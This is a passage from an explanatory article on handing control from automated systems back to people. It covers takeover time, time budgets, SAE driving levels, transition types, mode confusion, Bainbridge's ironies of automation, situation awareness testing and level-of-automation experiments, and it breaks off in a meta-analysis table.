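# Handing control back to people: takeover time, takeover quality and readiness when automation withdraws

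## What happens when a machine hands control back to a person?

A handback happens when an automated system returns control of a task to a person. Handbacks occur because most automation works only under the conditions its designers planned for, and a person has to handle the rest. The person's part, which is to notice, decide and act, is called the takeover. Pilots and plant operators dealt with handbacks long before drivers did, but a car on a motorway is the clearest example, and research on that case has grown steeply since about 2010.

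Suppose a car is driving itself at 120 km/h in motorway traffic while its driver reads. Two vehicles have collided ahead and block the lane. The car's sensors detect the obstruction, but the software cannot steer round it, so the car issues a takeover request, a chime and a dashboard message telling the driver to take over. When this goes well, it is over in a few seconds. The engineering body SAE International (2021) gives a very similar example in its standard vocabulary for driving automation, in which a feature that does all the driving in motorway jams meets a crash scene and issues a request, and the user steers round the crash by hand.

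### From the request to stable control

The table shows the car's progress during those seconds, assuming it holds its speed of about 33 metres per second. The times are round figures to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Moment | Seconds after the request | The automation | The driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving | before 0 | steers, brakes and monitors the road | reads |
| System limit detected | just before 0 | registers the blocked lane | reads |
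| Takeover request | 0 | sounds the alert, keeps driving | hears the alert |
| Eyes up | 0.8 | keeps driving | looks at the road |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.6 | keeps driving | grips the wheel |
| Decision | 2.5 | keeps driving | settles on a lane change |
| First deliberate input | 3 | gives up control | turns the wheel |
| End of the manoeuvre | 5.5 | off | is in the next lane |
| System limit reached | 7 | could no longer cope | passes the crash |
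| Stable control | some time later | off | drives as well as usual |

Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input, so here it is 3 seconds. Researchers have not always used the same endpoint. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report that defines common terms but prescribes no number of seconds, ends takeover time when the driver intervenes or switches the automation off. It also lists earlier steps that an experimenter can time, such as interrupting the other activity, looking at the centre of the road, moving a hand towards the wheel and touching the wheel or pedals. Some experimenters measure only as far as one of these steps, for instance when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, and still call the result takeover time.

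In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a Delft University of Technology review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) measure takeover time to the driver's first conscious input rather than to the moment the hands return to the wheel. In practice, that input means turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10 per cent. They argue that drivers return their hands to the wheel almost by reflex, and cite two studies (Zeeb and colleagues, 2016; Yoon and Ji, 2019) which found that the time drivers need to get into position does not change significantly between scenarios. If so, hard handbacks differ from easy ones mostly in how much thinking they demand, and a measurement that ends when the hands reach the wheel misses that difference.

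*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, lists the stages of a takeover as perceiving the signal, processing it, choosing a response, getting hands and feet back into place, and acting. In practice these stages overlap and their order can vary, so a driver may well grip the wheel before knowing what to do with it. The 2-degree threshold also can't distinguish a startled jerk of the wheel from a deliberate lane change, so either one ends the measured takeover time. Takeover time therefore measures when control begins, but it is a poor guide to whether the driver has understood the scene.

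Sometimes the automation fails without issuing a takeover request. For example, it may misread lane markings and steer in the wrong direction. The driver has to discover this kind of silent failure unaided. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow takeover time to start either at a request or at the critical event itself. ISO adds a separate measure for silent failures, decision time, which runs from when the driver detects the failure to when they decide to disengage the automation. Neither measure covers cases where the driver never notices the failure.

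Time budget is the time from the request to the limit, the point at which the automation can no longer cope. In the example it is 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues use Tanshi and Söffker's definition, which is the time the car would take to reach the limit if it kept its lane and present speed. At 120 km/h, a 7-second budget corresponds to about 233 metres of road, which would take roughly ten and a half seconds to cover at 80 km/h. Slowing down gives the driver more time, which is one reason an automated car may brake gently as it issues its request. How early the car can issue the request depends on how early it can detect the limit. It can give ample notice of a motorway exit because the exit is on the map, but it can warn of a crash scene only once its sensors can see it.

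The takeover buffer is what remains of the time budget once the driver has made the first input:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In the example, the 7-second budget consists of a 3-second takeover time and a 4-second buffer. These figures are realistic. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers travelling at 120 km/h with a 7-second budget had a mean takeover time of 2.89 seconds, which left an average buffer of a little over 4 seconds.

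An analyst can use the equation after a takeover to find the margin that was left, by subtracting the takeover time from the budget. A designer uses it in advance to set the budget, and has to predict how long this driver will need and then add a buffer. Liang and colleagues reserve the word "buffer" for this added time and give two reasons for it: the prediction will sometimes be wrong, and a driver under less time pressure takes over more safely and comfortably. The margin equals the buffer only when the prediction was right. If the designer had expected the reading driver to need 2 seconds and added 5, the budget would still be 7 seconds, but the driver, who took 3, would have had a margin of 4 seconds.

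The driver still has to carry out the manoeuvre within the buffer, so not all of it is spare time. ISO has a stricter quantity, remaining action time, which also subtracts the time the driver needs to deal with the situation. If a lane change takes 2.5 seconds, the 4-second buffer shrinks to 1.5 seconds, or about 50 metres of road before the crash. A heavier lorry or a busier adjacent lane could use up that distance even if the driver reacted just as quickly.

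The takeover continues after the lane change ends. Steering and speed control are often worse than the driver's own average for a while afterwards, and ISO uses the term "control stabilisation phase" for the interval until they recover. ISO judges recovery against how an average driver performs in ordinary manual driving. The manoeuvre changes gradually into stabilisation, so the exact boundary can be hard to determine.

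### Supervisory control and the driving levels

The driver in the example occupies an odd position, having chosen the destination and switched the system on and then turned to a book. Engineers have a general name for the arrangement in which a person sets goals and watches while a machine acts on them: supervisory control. Whether the reading driver counts as a supervisor depends on the kind of automation in the car. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, of which three matter most for handbacks:

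- Level 2, partial automation: the system steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road throughout and steps in whenever necessary.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request.
- Level 4, high automation: the system does all the driving under set conditions and deals with its own failures, so nobody has to take over.

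Level 2 is supervisory control in the full sense, in which the driver sets the goals and watches the road. At Level 3 the driver still sets the goals but no longer has to watch, so after a takeover request the driver has to regain physical control and situation awareness at the same time. Situation awareness is a working picture of the traffic and what it will do next, and a driver who has been reading has not been building one. Most of the time a hazy picture is enough, as on a motorway with a gap in the next lane, but it is more dangerous when a motorcycle is in that gap.

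The levels assign roles and do not describe how people behave. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021), the ISO edition of the same vocabulary, gives the example of a driver who neglects to monitor the road while using adaptive cruise control but still has the role of driver. A person who reads in a Level 2 car is in much the same mental state as a person who reads in a Level 3 car, but has far less protection. The Level 2 system may switch off at the moment it issues an alert, or may fail without issuing one. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it asks the person to take over. The vocabulary gives no more exact figure, so manufacturers decide the length of the time budget.

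### When nobody takes over

If the driver is asleep, ill or simply does not respond, the automation needs its own fallback, a minimal risk manoeuvre, which usually means stopping the car. The manoeuvre aims for what SAE International calls the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A Level 4 system must be able to reach this condition without help, for example by pulling on to the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. A Level 3 system may manage it in some places, such as where the shoulder is clear, but cannot guarantee it everywhere, so the person remains the official fallback.

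If the driver of a Level 3 car ignores the request to take over, a further function may brake the car to a controlled stop in its own path. SAE International calls this a failure mitigation strategy and treats it as separate from the driving automation. The distinction matters to engineers assigning a level to the car, but for the driver it makes no difference which system stops the car, and the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" covers both.

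A stop intended to minimize risk still carries some risk. A car standing in a live motorway lane is an obstacle to the traffic behind it, and one that stops in front of a crash leaves its passengers no nearer to their destination. Designers still plan for a person to take over because a competent takeover is often better than a stop. But a clumsy takeover may be worse, and the system has to ask the driver to take over without knowing for certain which it will get.

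### What a handback can cost

The most obvious problem is delay. The car keeps moving while the driver looks up and works out what is happening, and if takeover time exceeds the time budget, the driver's first input comes too late. Takeover times have a long upper tail, as Liang and colleagues stress, so a time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for some others.

Takeover quality, meaning how safely and smoothly a person controls the car after taking over, needs its own measures, because a quick takeover may be a bad one. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with a 5-second time budget made their first input after 2.10 seconds on average, against 2.89 seconds for those with 7 seconds. But across the literature that Liang and colleagues review, tight budgets go with poorer driving, because hurried drivers brake or swerve harder than the situation requires.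 A short takeover time can therefore be a sign of pressure. Measures of takeover quality also depend on the scene. ISO gives the example of a swerve, which may prevent a collision on an empty road and cause one when there is traffic alongside.

The industry seems to have begun treating takeover as a distinct skill. SAE International's *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July, sets out an examination for people who test vehicles with automated driving features. It doesn't help the person reading in the opening example, who may never have practised a takeover before having to do one.

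A handback can also affect how the driver responds to the next one. A driver who has had a fright may trust the system less, and one who received a request long before there was anything to see may take it for a false alarm and respond more slowly to another. Trust can also fall after a safe takeover. Experimenters often treat a long minimum time to collision as a mark of quality because it means the car never came close to hitting anything. But Radlmayr and colleagues argued in 2018 that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant. Liang and colleagues add that this can lower trust and make drivers less willing to use the system at all. There is less evidence for these effects than for delay. The earlier reviews that Liang and colleagues draw on mostly collected vehicle measurements and reaction times and paid less attention to what drivers felt. Much of the experimental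 work also covers only a single short session, which makes changes in trust hard to observe.

### Beyond the car

The timeline isn't limited to drivers in cars. An airline pilot who has monitored an autopilot for hours may have to fly by hand moments after it disconnects, often because of the fault that made it disconnect. A remote operator may receive the request in a control room. In SAE International's example, a driverless car reaches a crash scene and hands control to a distant person, who steers it over a wireless link. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, may get stuck partway and hand the task to a person, who has to work out what it has already done before continuing.

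## What kinds of control transition are there?

The motorway handback is one kind of control transition, which is any change in whether a person or automation performs a task. Switching on cruise control counts, and so does a car braking by itself for a pedestrian. In *Human factors of transitions in automated driving*, Lu, Happee and colleagues (2016) sort the transitions in cars by who starts them, who is in control afterwards, and whether they had to happen. A transition is optional when the driver prefers it but nothing requires it. It is mandatory when whoever has control can no longer cope, or when a rule obliges them to give it up.

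| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Optional or mandatory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Optional | On a quiet motorway, a driver switches off adaptive cruise control |
| Driver | Driver | Mandatory | A driver sees that the car has missed an obstacle and brakes, with no alert from the car |
| Driver | Automation | Optional | A driver switches adaptive cruise control on |
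| Driver | Automation | Mandatory | A driver with chest pains hands over to the car |
| Automation | Driver | Mandatory | The car detects a blocked lane and issues a takeover request |
| Automation | Automation | Mandatory | The car brakes because the driver has not reacted to a stopped vehicle |

The table has no optional transitions started by the automation. Lu and colleagues argue that software follows rules and has no preferences, so any transition it starts is mandatory by definition. This stretches the meaning of "mandatory", since it covers both a handback before a crash scene and the handbacks in an experiment they describe by Merat and colleagues (2014), in which the car returned control every six minutes to keep the driver involved.

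Lu and colleagues expect more trouble when control passes to the party that did not start the transition. A driver who decides to take the wheel is usually ready for it, while a driver who receives a takeover request may not be. The same applies when a driver who feels ill hands control to a car that may not be able to handle the road.

### Requests, silence and urgency

Lu and colleagues' classification does not depend on whether the driver gets any notice. A car that issues a takeover request and keeps driving for seven seconds falls in the same category as a traffic-jam assistant that disengages because the driver's hands have been off the wheel too long (10 to 30 seconds, depending on the manufacturer, when Lu and colleagues were writing). A silent failure is included only if the driver catches it, and it then counts as a mandatory transition started by the driver. Lu and colleagues leave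 out failures that the driver never notices and takeover requests that nobody answers, because they classify transitions in retrospect and include only those that succeeded. This restriction suits their aim of describing what driver and car actually did, but it excludes the most dangerous handbacks.

They also considered sorting transitions by urgency but decided against it, because what counts as critical depends on the road, the visibility and the driver's reactions. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, cite a taxonomy by McCall and colleagues (2019) that does separate scheduled transitions, such as leaving the motorway at a planned exit, from emergencies. Ríos Insua and colleagues propose a method, tried only in simulation, that treats urgency as a matter of degree. The car repeatedly estimates the probability that it will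 leave its design conditions within a short period, such as the next five seconds. It issues a standard warning when the estimate passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one.

### Trading control and sharing it

Researchers speak of trading control when one party performs a task at a time and control passes from one to the other. A traded handback can still be partial, because the car may return the steering but keep controlling the speed. Lu and colleagues track steering and speed separately, so they can describe a partial handback.

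In shared control, the driver and the car work on the same task at the same time. A lane-keeping system, for example, may push the steering wheel gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver also steers, and the car follows the combined effect. A handback can then happen gradually as the driver's share of control grows, which makes takeover time hard to define. Shared control is attractive because a driver who never stops steering may stay more aware of the traffic. Lu and colleagues thought the early results promising, especially for automation that drives imperfectly, but the six types cover only traded control.

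The terms "shared control" and "traded control" are easy to confuse. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) at one point reverses their usual meanings, defining traded control as both parties being active at once and shared control as taking turns. It also uses "shared control" for an arrangement in which the driver delegates a whole subtask, such as maintaining speed. It calls this sharing at the level of tasks, as opposed to blending both parties' inputs to the same control. Lu and colleagues would class the delegation of speed as traded control.

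### Mode confusion

Automation often has several modes, and mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which one is active. Suppose a Level 3 car reaches the end of the stretch where the driver may look away, and drops to Level 2. It still steers and keeps its distance, so the ride feels the same, but the driver now has to watch the road. A driver who misses the dashboard message will go on reading. By the classification in the table, no control transition has occurred, because the car still controls both steering and speed. Lu and colleagues explicitly exclude mode errors. They have a separate category, the monitoring transition, for changes in how closely the driver watches, but no such change would occur here until the driver looked up.

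Confusion of this kind can produce a gap in control or a clash. A gap occurs when the driver believes the car is steering but it is not. For instance, a driver may pull the lever to switch the automation on and take the click for confirmation, although the system has not engaged because it cannot detect the lane markings. A clash occurs when the driver and the software steer against each other. The driver can feel this through the wheel and end it by overpowering the system or switching it off. A gap gives no such signal, and on a straight road the car may take some seconds to drift far enough for anyone to notice.

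### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

"Who is in control?" turns out to be several questions. Research on shared control separates four things that everyday speech runs together:

- Control is actually influencing what happens, by steering or braking for example.
- Ability is having the means to do so well, which includes skill, time and a sufficient view of the situation.
- Authority is being allowed to act, or being allowed to decide who acts.
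- Responsibility is a duty before the event and accountability after it.

Ability makes control possible, authority permits it, and responsibility gives a person a reason to exercise it. In a well-designed system, nobody is responsible for more than they have the authority and ability to handle, and nobody has authority over something they are unable to do. Designers sometimes break the second rule on purpose. For example, a car that brakes automatically in an emergency may let the driver override it because the law holds the driver responsible, even though the driver is less able than the car at that moment.

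In the motorway handback, ability, authority, control and responsibility separate within seconds. Before the request, the car has control, but the reading driver has the authority to take the wheel at any time. The request adds a duty to respond while the driver is still looking at the book and not yet able to drive safely. Three seconds later the driver turns the wheel and now has control, authority and responsibility, but has perhaps seen only the crash and not the motorcycle in the next lane. The car's sensors may have been tracking that motorcycle for some time, but their data no longer affects the steering. If the two collide, the driver will be recorded as having been in full control.

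Some designs keep the automation engaged until the driver's hands are on the wheel and applying force. This prevents a gap in control, but it does less to ensure that the driver is able to take over, if Liang and colleagues are right that drivers return their hands to the wheel almost by reflex.

### Four hard cases

When a driver brakes because he distrusts the car, he starts the transition and is in control afterwards, but whether the transition was mandatory depends on what he believed. Lu and colleagues call such a transition mandatory when the driver diagnoses that the automation is unable to drive. On that wording, a driver who is convinced that the car will not stop makes a mandatory transition even if he is mistaken, while one who merely feels uneasy makes an optional one. The vehicle's data would look the same in both cases. Drivers' beliefs about what is coming seem to matter. *Why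 do drivers and automation disengage the automation* (2023), based on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and FSD Beta, includes anticipation among the reasons why drivers switch them off. It is better to record the driver's belief and the car's actual ability separately than to combine them in one label.

When a system switches off because the driver touched the wheel, who started the transition depends on what the driver intended. A driver who meant to steer started it. If the driver was only shifting position, a software rule handed over control that nobody asked for, and the case fits better with the hands-off disengagement, which Lu and colleagues count as started by the automation. Such accidents are plausible, since *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) links even small steering movements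 and speed changes to Autopilot disengagements. The study covers only two drivers over 98 trips, so it is weak evidence of how common these accidents are. An accidental disengagement can also cause mode confusion, because a driver who did not mean to switch the system off has no reason to check whether it is still on.

A driverless car stopped behind a parked lorry may propose a way round it for a remote adviser in a control room to approve. The car does all the steering and braking, so no control transition has occurred in Lu and colleagues' terms. But a decision has still passed to the adviser, along with authority and probably some responsibility. The adviser's ability to make that decision depends on what the camera feed shows.

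A chatbot may bring in a colleague but stay in the conversation. The transition is mandatory if a rule made the chatbot start it, but who has control afterwards depends on what the chatbot can still do. If it only drafts replies for the colleague to send, the colleague has control. If both can write to the customer, they share control, and the gap and the clash described in the car example can both occur. The customer's question may go unanswered because the colleague assumes the chatbot will reply while the chatbot is waiting for the colleague, or the customer may get two different answers. The customer may also experience a kind of mode confusion, because they can't be sure who wrote the last message.

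### How many real transitions are optional?

Most experiments put a driver in a simulator and issue a takeover request, but in ordinary driving with today's assistance systems, most takeovers start with the driver. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), Schwager, Grimm and colleagues lent cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting and asked them to say aloud, after each intervention, why they had taken over. The cars had a Level 1 system that controlled speed, slowing for bends and speed limits and following the vehicle ahead, while the driver steered. The final data covered 17 drivers, about 93 hours and 3,335 interventions, or one every 1.7 minutes.

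Weighting each driver equally, Schwager and colleagues attributed 53.7 per cent of the interventions to personal preference. In these cases the system was working as designed, but the driver wanted, for example, to go faster on a straight road or brake later for a roundabout. Another 27.7 per cent came from traffic situations the system wasn't designed to handle, most often giving way or stopping at a red light, and 12.3 per cent corrected wrong information from sensors or maps. A little over 2 per cent were unintentional.

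So about half of the interventions were optional. That figure depends on a generous definition, because Schwager and colleagues count a driver using a lever to raise the set speed slightly, which Lu and colleagues do not regard as a transition. Excluding lever adjustments on straight roads, which were nearly a fifth of all interventions, lowers the optional share to roughly 43 per cent. Excluding brief presses of the accelerator would lower it further. The drivers were also employees of the manufacturer who knew the system and their route well and had been told to use the system as much as possible.

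Drivers also take over tasks that the automation could do. *Characterizing the use of Tesla's Auto Lane Change Feature in Driver-Initiated Maneuvers* (2022) covers 5,154 lane changes by 19 drivers. The drivers changed lanes by hand more often than with the automatic feature, even though they drove more with Autopilot than without it.

Lu and colleagues describe work from the late 1990s on automated highways, which looked at drivers entering the automated lane as well as leaving it. Since about 2010, research on automated driving has concentrated on takeover requests, with good reason, because a late response to one can kill somebody and a preference for faster cornering usually does not. But this focus has left optional transitions poorly understood. *Cross-Platform Simulation Architecture with application to truck platooning impact assessment* (Ladino, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), which simulates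 lorries driving in convoy, ties mandatory transitions to particular events and models optional ones as random. The commuters' interventions were far from random, since six of the 17 drivers accounted for over 80 per cent of the cases in which someone delayed slowing for a lower speed limit.

A count of disengagements is therefore a poor measure of how often automation fails, since many reflect only the driver's preferences. Still, drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied with the system (a rank correlation of −0.60). With 17 drivers, the size of that link is uncertain. Schwager and colleagues found a significant link for interventions the system could in principle have made unnecessary, but no significant link for those in situations it wasn't designed to handle. In so small a group, the difference between the two correlations is too small to show that the second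 kind matters less to drivers' satisfaction.

Takeover times from simulators are also of limited use for understanding these transitions. A driver who steps in unprompted has already seen a reason to, so there is no request from which to time the response. In NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a project for the US road safety regulator, 120 drivers covered 70,384 miles with steering and speed both automated. They generally behaved like people supervising the system and were receptive to its requests to intervene. A simulator participant who has been told to read is in a different position. Equally, findings from Level 2 driving may not apply to Level 3, where a driver who is reading will not notice most of the things that made the Porsche commuters step in. At Level 3, optional takeovers are probably rarer and mandatory ones, which the simulators were built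 to study, a larger share of the total.

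## Why do people who watch automation lose the ability to step in?

People who watch automation step in late and clumsily even when they are looking in the right place, as plant operators, pilots and Level 2 drivers should be. This is harder to explain than why a driver who is reading misses what happens on the road. Psychologists encountered this problem in control rooms decades before cars could steer themselves.

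Later researchers keep returning to the explanation that Bainbridge, who wrote mainly about process plants, gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that a designer who regards operators as unreliable automates every task he can and leaves them the ones he cannot think how to automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection and tend to be rare and difficult. Operators also have to monitor the automation, and they no longer get the everyday practice that would prepare them for either job.

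Physical skills, particularly timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has been monitoring an automated process for a long time may control it like a beginner. When moving a process to a new level, an experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner overcorrects and the output swings above and below the target. If the output swings after the expert takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his adjustment. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the task requires more skill than usual.

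Operators lose knowledge in a similar way. People remember how a process behaves by using that knowledge and seeing whether it worked, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She reported a concern that the first people to monitor automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would not have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant's state, which takes time to build. She noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A 7-second time budget gives a driver less than a hundredth of that. A motorway is simpler than a chemical plant, but the driver is still in the position she described, acting on minimum information because checking and thinking would take too long.

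Bainbridge cited vigilance research, going back to Mackworth in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because the plant uses a computer to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that either.

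Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because operators of a plant that almost never fails get none of the practice that frequent alarms would give them. She argued that the response to failures that develop within seconds and without warning must be automatic, and that a plant should not be built if this response cannot be made reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

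Bainbridge's argument rests on reasoning, scattered studies and anecdotes from industry, so it predicts the direction of effects but not their size. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies it to the discipline of human factors itself. The paper argues that specialists use tools, mainly training, procedures, design and automation, to control the variability of human performance, although few of these tools would work without that variability. Bainbridge had noticed one instance, in which a company trains operators to follow instructions and then relies on them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

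### Situation awareness and how to measure it

Psychologists later named Bainbridge's running picture "situation awareness" and developed a way to test it. Endsley, an engineer who has done much of the work on the subject, divides it into three levels. At the first, perception, a driver sees a motorcycle in the mirror. At the second, comprehension, he understands that it is closing on the gap he would need for a lane change. At the third, projection, he foresees that it will be alongside him in two seconds. A driver who reaches only the first level can see the motorcycle and still hit it.

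The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, Kaber's 2000 report to NASA, describes a version for airline pilots. The experimenter freezes a flight simulator at a moment the pilot cannot predict and hides the displays. The pilot then answers questions from a stock of about 45, of which 20 concern perception, 16 comprehension and 9 projection. A perception question might ask for the present altitude or heading. The software compares the answers with the simulator's record, and the flight resumes where it stopped. The pilot's score at each level is the percentage of correct answers.

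SAGAT compares people's answers with what is actually happening, which a questionnaire about how aware they felt could not do. But the blank screens make it partly a test of memory. A pilot who has forgotten the altitude but could find it in a second gets no credit. The questions may also teach participants what to look at before the next freeze. A scenario can also be too familiar. Kaber planned to have private pilots fly a re-creation of the approach to Cali, Colombia, where an American Airlines flight crashed in 1995. The team needed a different scenario for airline pilots, because they usually know the major accidents and their causes, so the error would not be unfamiliar to them.

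### The experiment by Endsley and Kiris

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested whether lost awareness accounts for slow recovery. Their participants performed a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. The researchers compared five divisions of the work, which the American research organisation MITRE lists in a paper on automation in aviation:

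- With no automation, the person decides and acts alone.
- With decision support, the system makes suggestions, and the person decides and acts.
- With consensual AI, the system decides and acts if the person agrees.
- With monitored AI, the system decides and acts unless the person vetoes it.
- With full automation, the system decides and acts, and the person does nothing.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who had been given decisions had not worked through the information as they would have if they had needed to choose.

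This experiment measured the time to make a decision, so the result does not depend on a loss of manual skill. It isolates the part of a takeover that Bainbridge discussed under knowledge and working memory. Fatigue from overwork is also an unlikely explanation, because the participants' workload did not differ significantly between levels of automation. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, cite the experiment in arguing that people outside the control loop stop understanding how the process is changing, and so lack the understanding they need to recover. Awareness and decision speed fell together in this experiment, but that does not prove that the loss of awareness slowed the decisions.

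### Five ways to lose the picture

Passive processing is only one way that people watching automation can lose awareness. The others often occur alongside it, but each has a different remedy.

Choosing a route requires someone to find out about the roads, compare them and later see whether the choice was good. A person who only approves a route can skip all of this and still be paying attention. Telling people to concentrate harder does little to prevent this passive processing, because they have no decision to make. To prevent it, a designer has to leave some choices to the person, even if the machine would choose better.

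A lapse of vigilance is a failure of attention after a long period in which little happens. It affects even people who are trying hard, so more motivation will not remove it. Shorter watches, alarms and other tasks may help.

Complacency differs from a lapse of vigilance, though in both the person misses something that was there to see. Kaber and Endsley describe complacency as excessive trust in a system's performance, which usually develops with highly reliable automation. A complacent operator has decided, perhaps without noticing, that the system needs little checking, and this may be reasonable most of the time. A driver whose car has held its lane for thousands of kilometres has good reason to expect it to keep doing so, but that record is no help when it does not. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off from Detroit without setting the wing flaps properly. They relied on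 a warning system to catch that mistake, but it failed to sound, and only one person on board survived.

Without feedback, even an attentive and suspicious person can miss a fault. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can camouflage a fault by correcting for its effects, until the fault is too large to correct. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, on which an engine gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, and the pilot noticed nothing wrong until the autopilot could no longer do so. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have felt the need for more and more correction. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

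The last problem is the person's mental model, the idea of how a system works that they use to predict what it will do. Their model of the traffic or the plant can go out of date while they aren't following it. Their model of the automation may have been wrong all along, for instance if they think a lane-keeping system can see roadworks. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list complexity and poor mental models among the causes of trouble with automation. The slides also divide the out-of-the-loop problem into two tasks, detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in.

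A takeover request alerts the driver to the need to step in. This makes up for a lapse of vigilance, and for complacency too if the car detects that it has reached its limit. The driver must still work out the state of the traffic, with a mental model that may be several minutes old.

### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers often describe a person as in, on or out of the loop, depending on whether they have control and how well they monitor what is going on. A driver who steers and pays attention to the traffic is in the loop. One who lets the car steer but monitors it well enough to step in is on the loop. One who neither controls the car nor monitors it well enough to step in is out of the loop.

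A Level 2 driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about a meeting would be classed as on the loop by eye tracking. But if he doesn't register the brake lights ahead, he is not monitoring well enough to step in, so by the definition he is out of the loop. The definition is right about this case only because it includes the words "well enough to step in", and nobody can observe whether he meets that condition until he has to step in. Bainbridge's operators likewise could look at a reading and write it down without noticing what it was.

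A driver who steers by hand while thinking about his meeting is harder to classify. He has control, so he is not out of the loop by this definition, but he is barely monitoring and could also be late to brake. His advantage over the man in the Level 2 car is that he has to take in at least the lane markings to steer, and a drifting car may bring his mind back to the road. It seems better to treat control and monitoring as separate matters of degree than to sort drivers into three categories.

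How often drivers using partial automation fall out of the loop is uncertain. Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describes the earlier literature as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, but others did not. Some found that the system left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Counting glances away from the road would also miss drivers who are watching the road but thinking about something else.

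### Does more automation always make recovery worse?

If passive processing is the main problem, recovery should get worse as the machine does more of the work. Kaber and Endsley tested this with ten levels of automation instead of five. The levels differed in whether the person, the computer or both handled each of four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty students played a simulation in which they earned rewards for eliminating coloured boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre of the screen. There were always too many boxes to clear, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, control returned to the student three times, at random moments, for a minute each. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked SAGAT questions.

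While the automation was working, students handled the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped to carry out the plan. After a handback, students took longer to recover and handled fewer boxes if they had been working at automation levels that had them queue boxes in advance for the computer. Kaber and Endsley explain that these students were thinking about future boxes and overlooked what was happening at the time. The fuller report, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found more generally that recovery suffered when the computer took over implementation.

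Awareness followed a different pattern. Only comprehension differed significantly between the levels, and it was better when the computer selected the strategy or helped to select it. Students understood the state of the task better under full automation than under manual control, which seems to contradict Endsley and Kiris. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning and selecting took up time that the students needed to look at the boxes. At the level called automated decision making, comprehension was good but recovery was poor, so a person may understand a situation and still be slow to act on it. The researchers measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so the experiment can't be used to determine how the two were related at any particular handback.

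Results like these led Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey to carry out a meta-analysis in 2014. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine did more of a given kind of work, or did work at a later stage. The stages run from gathering information, through analysing it and selecting an action, to carrying the action out. They hypothesised a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, named because a taller tree falls harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) restates the hypothesis as the claim that more automation improves performance and lightens workload while the automation works, but harms performance more when it fails.

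The meta-analysis used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. A value of +1 means that the outcome rises at every step up in automation, −1 that it falls at every step, and 0 that there is no consistent trend.

| Outcome | Studies | Pooled tau | Studies in which it rose, showed no trend, fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 12, 3, 1 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 1, 3, 5 |
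| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2, 4, 6 |

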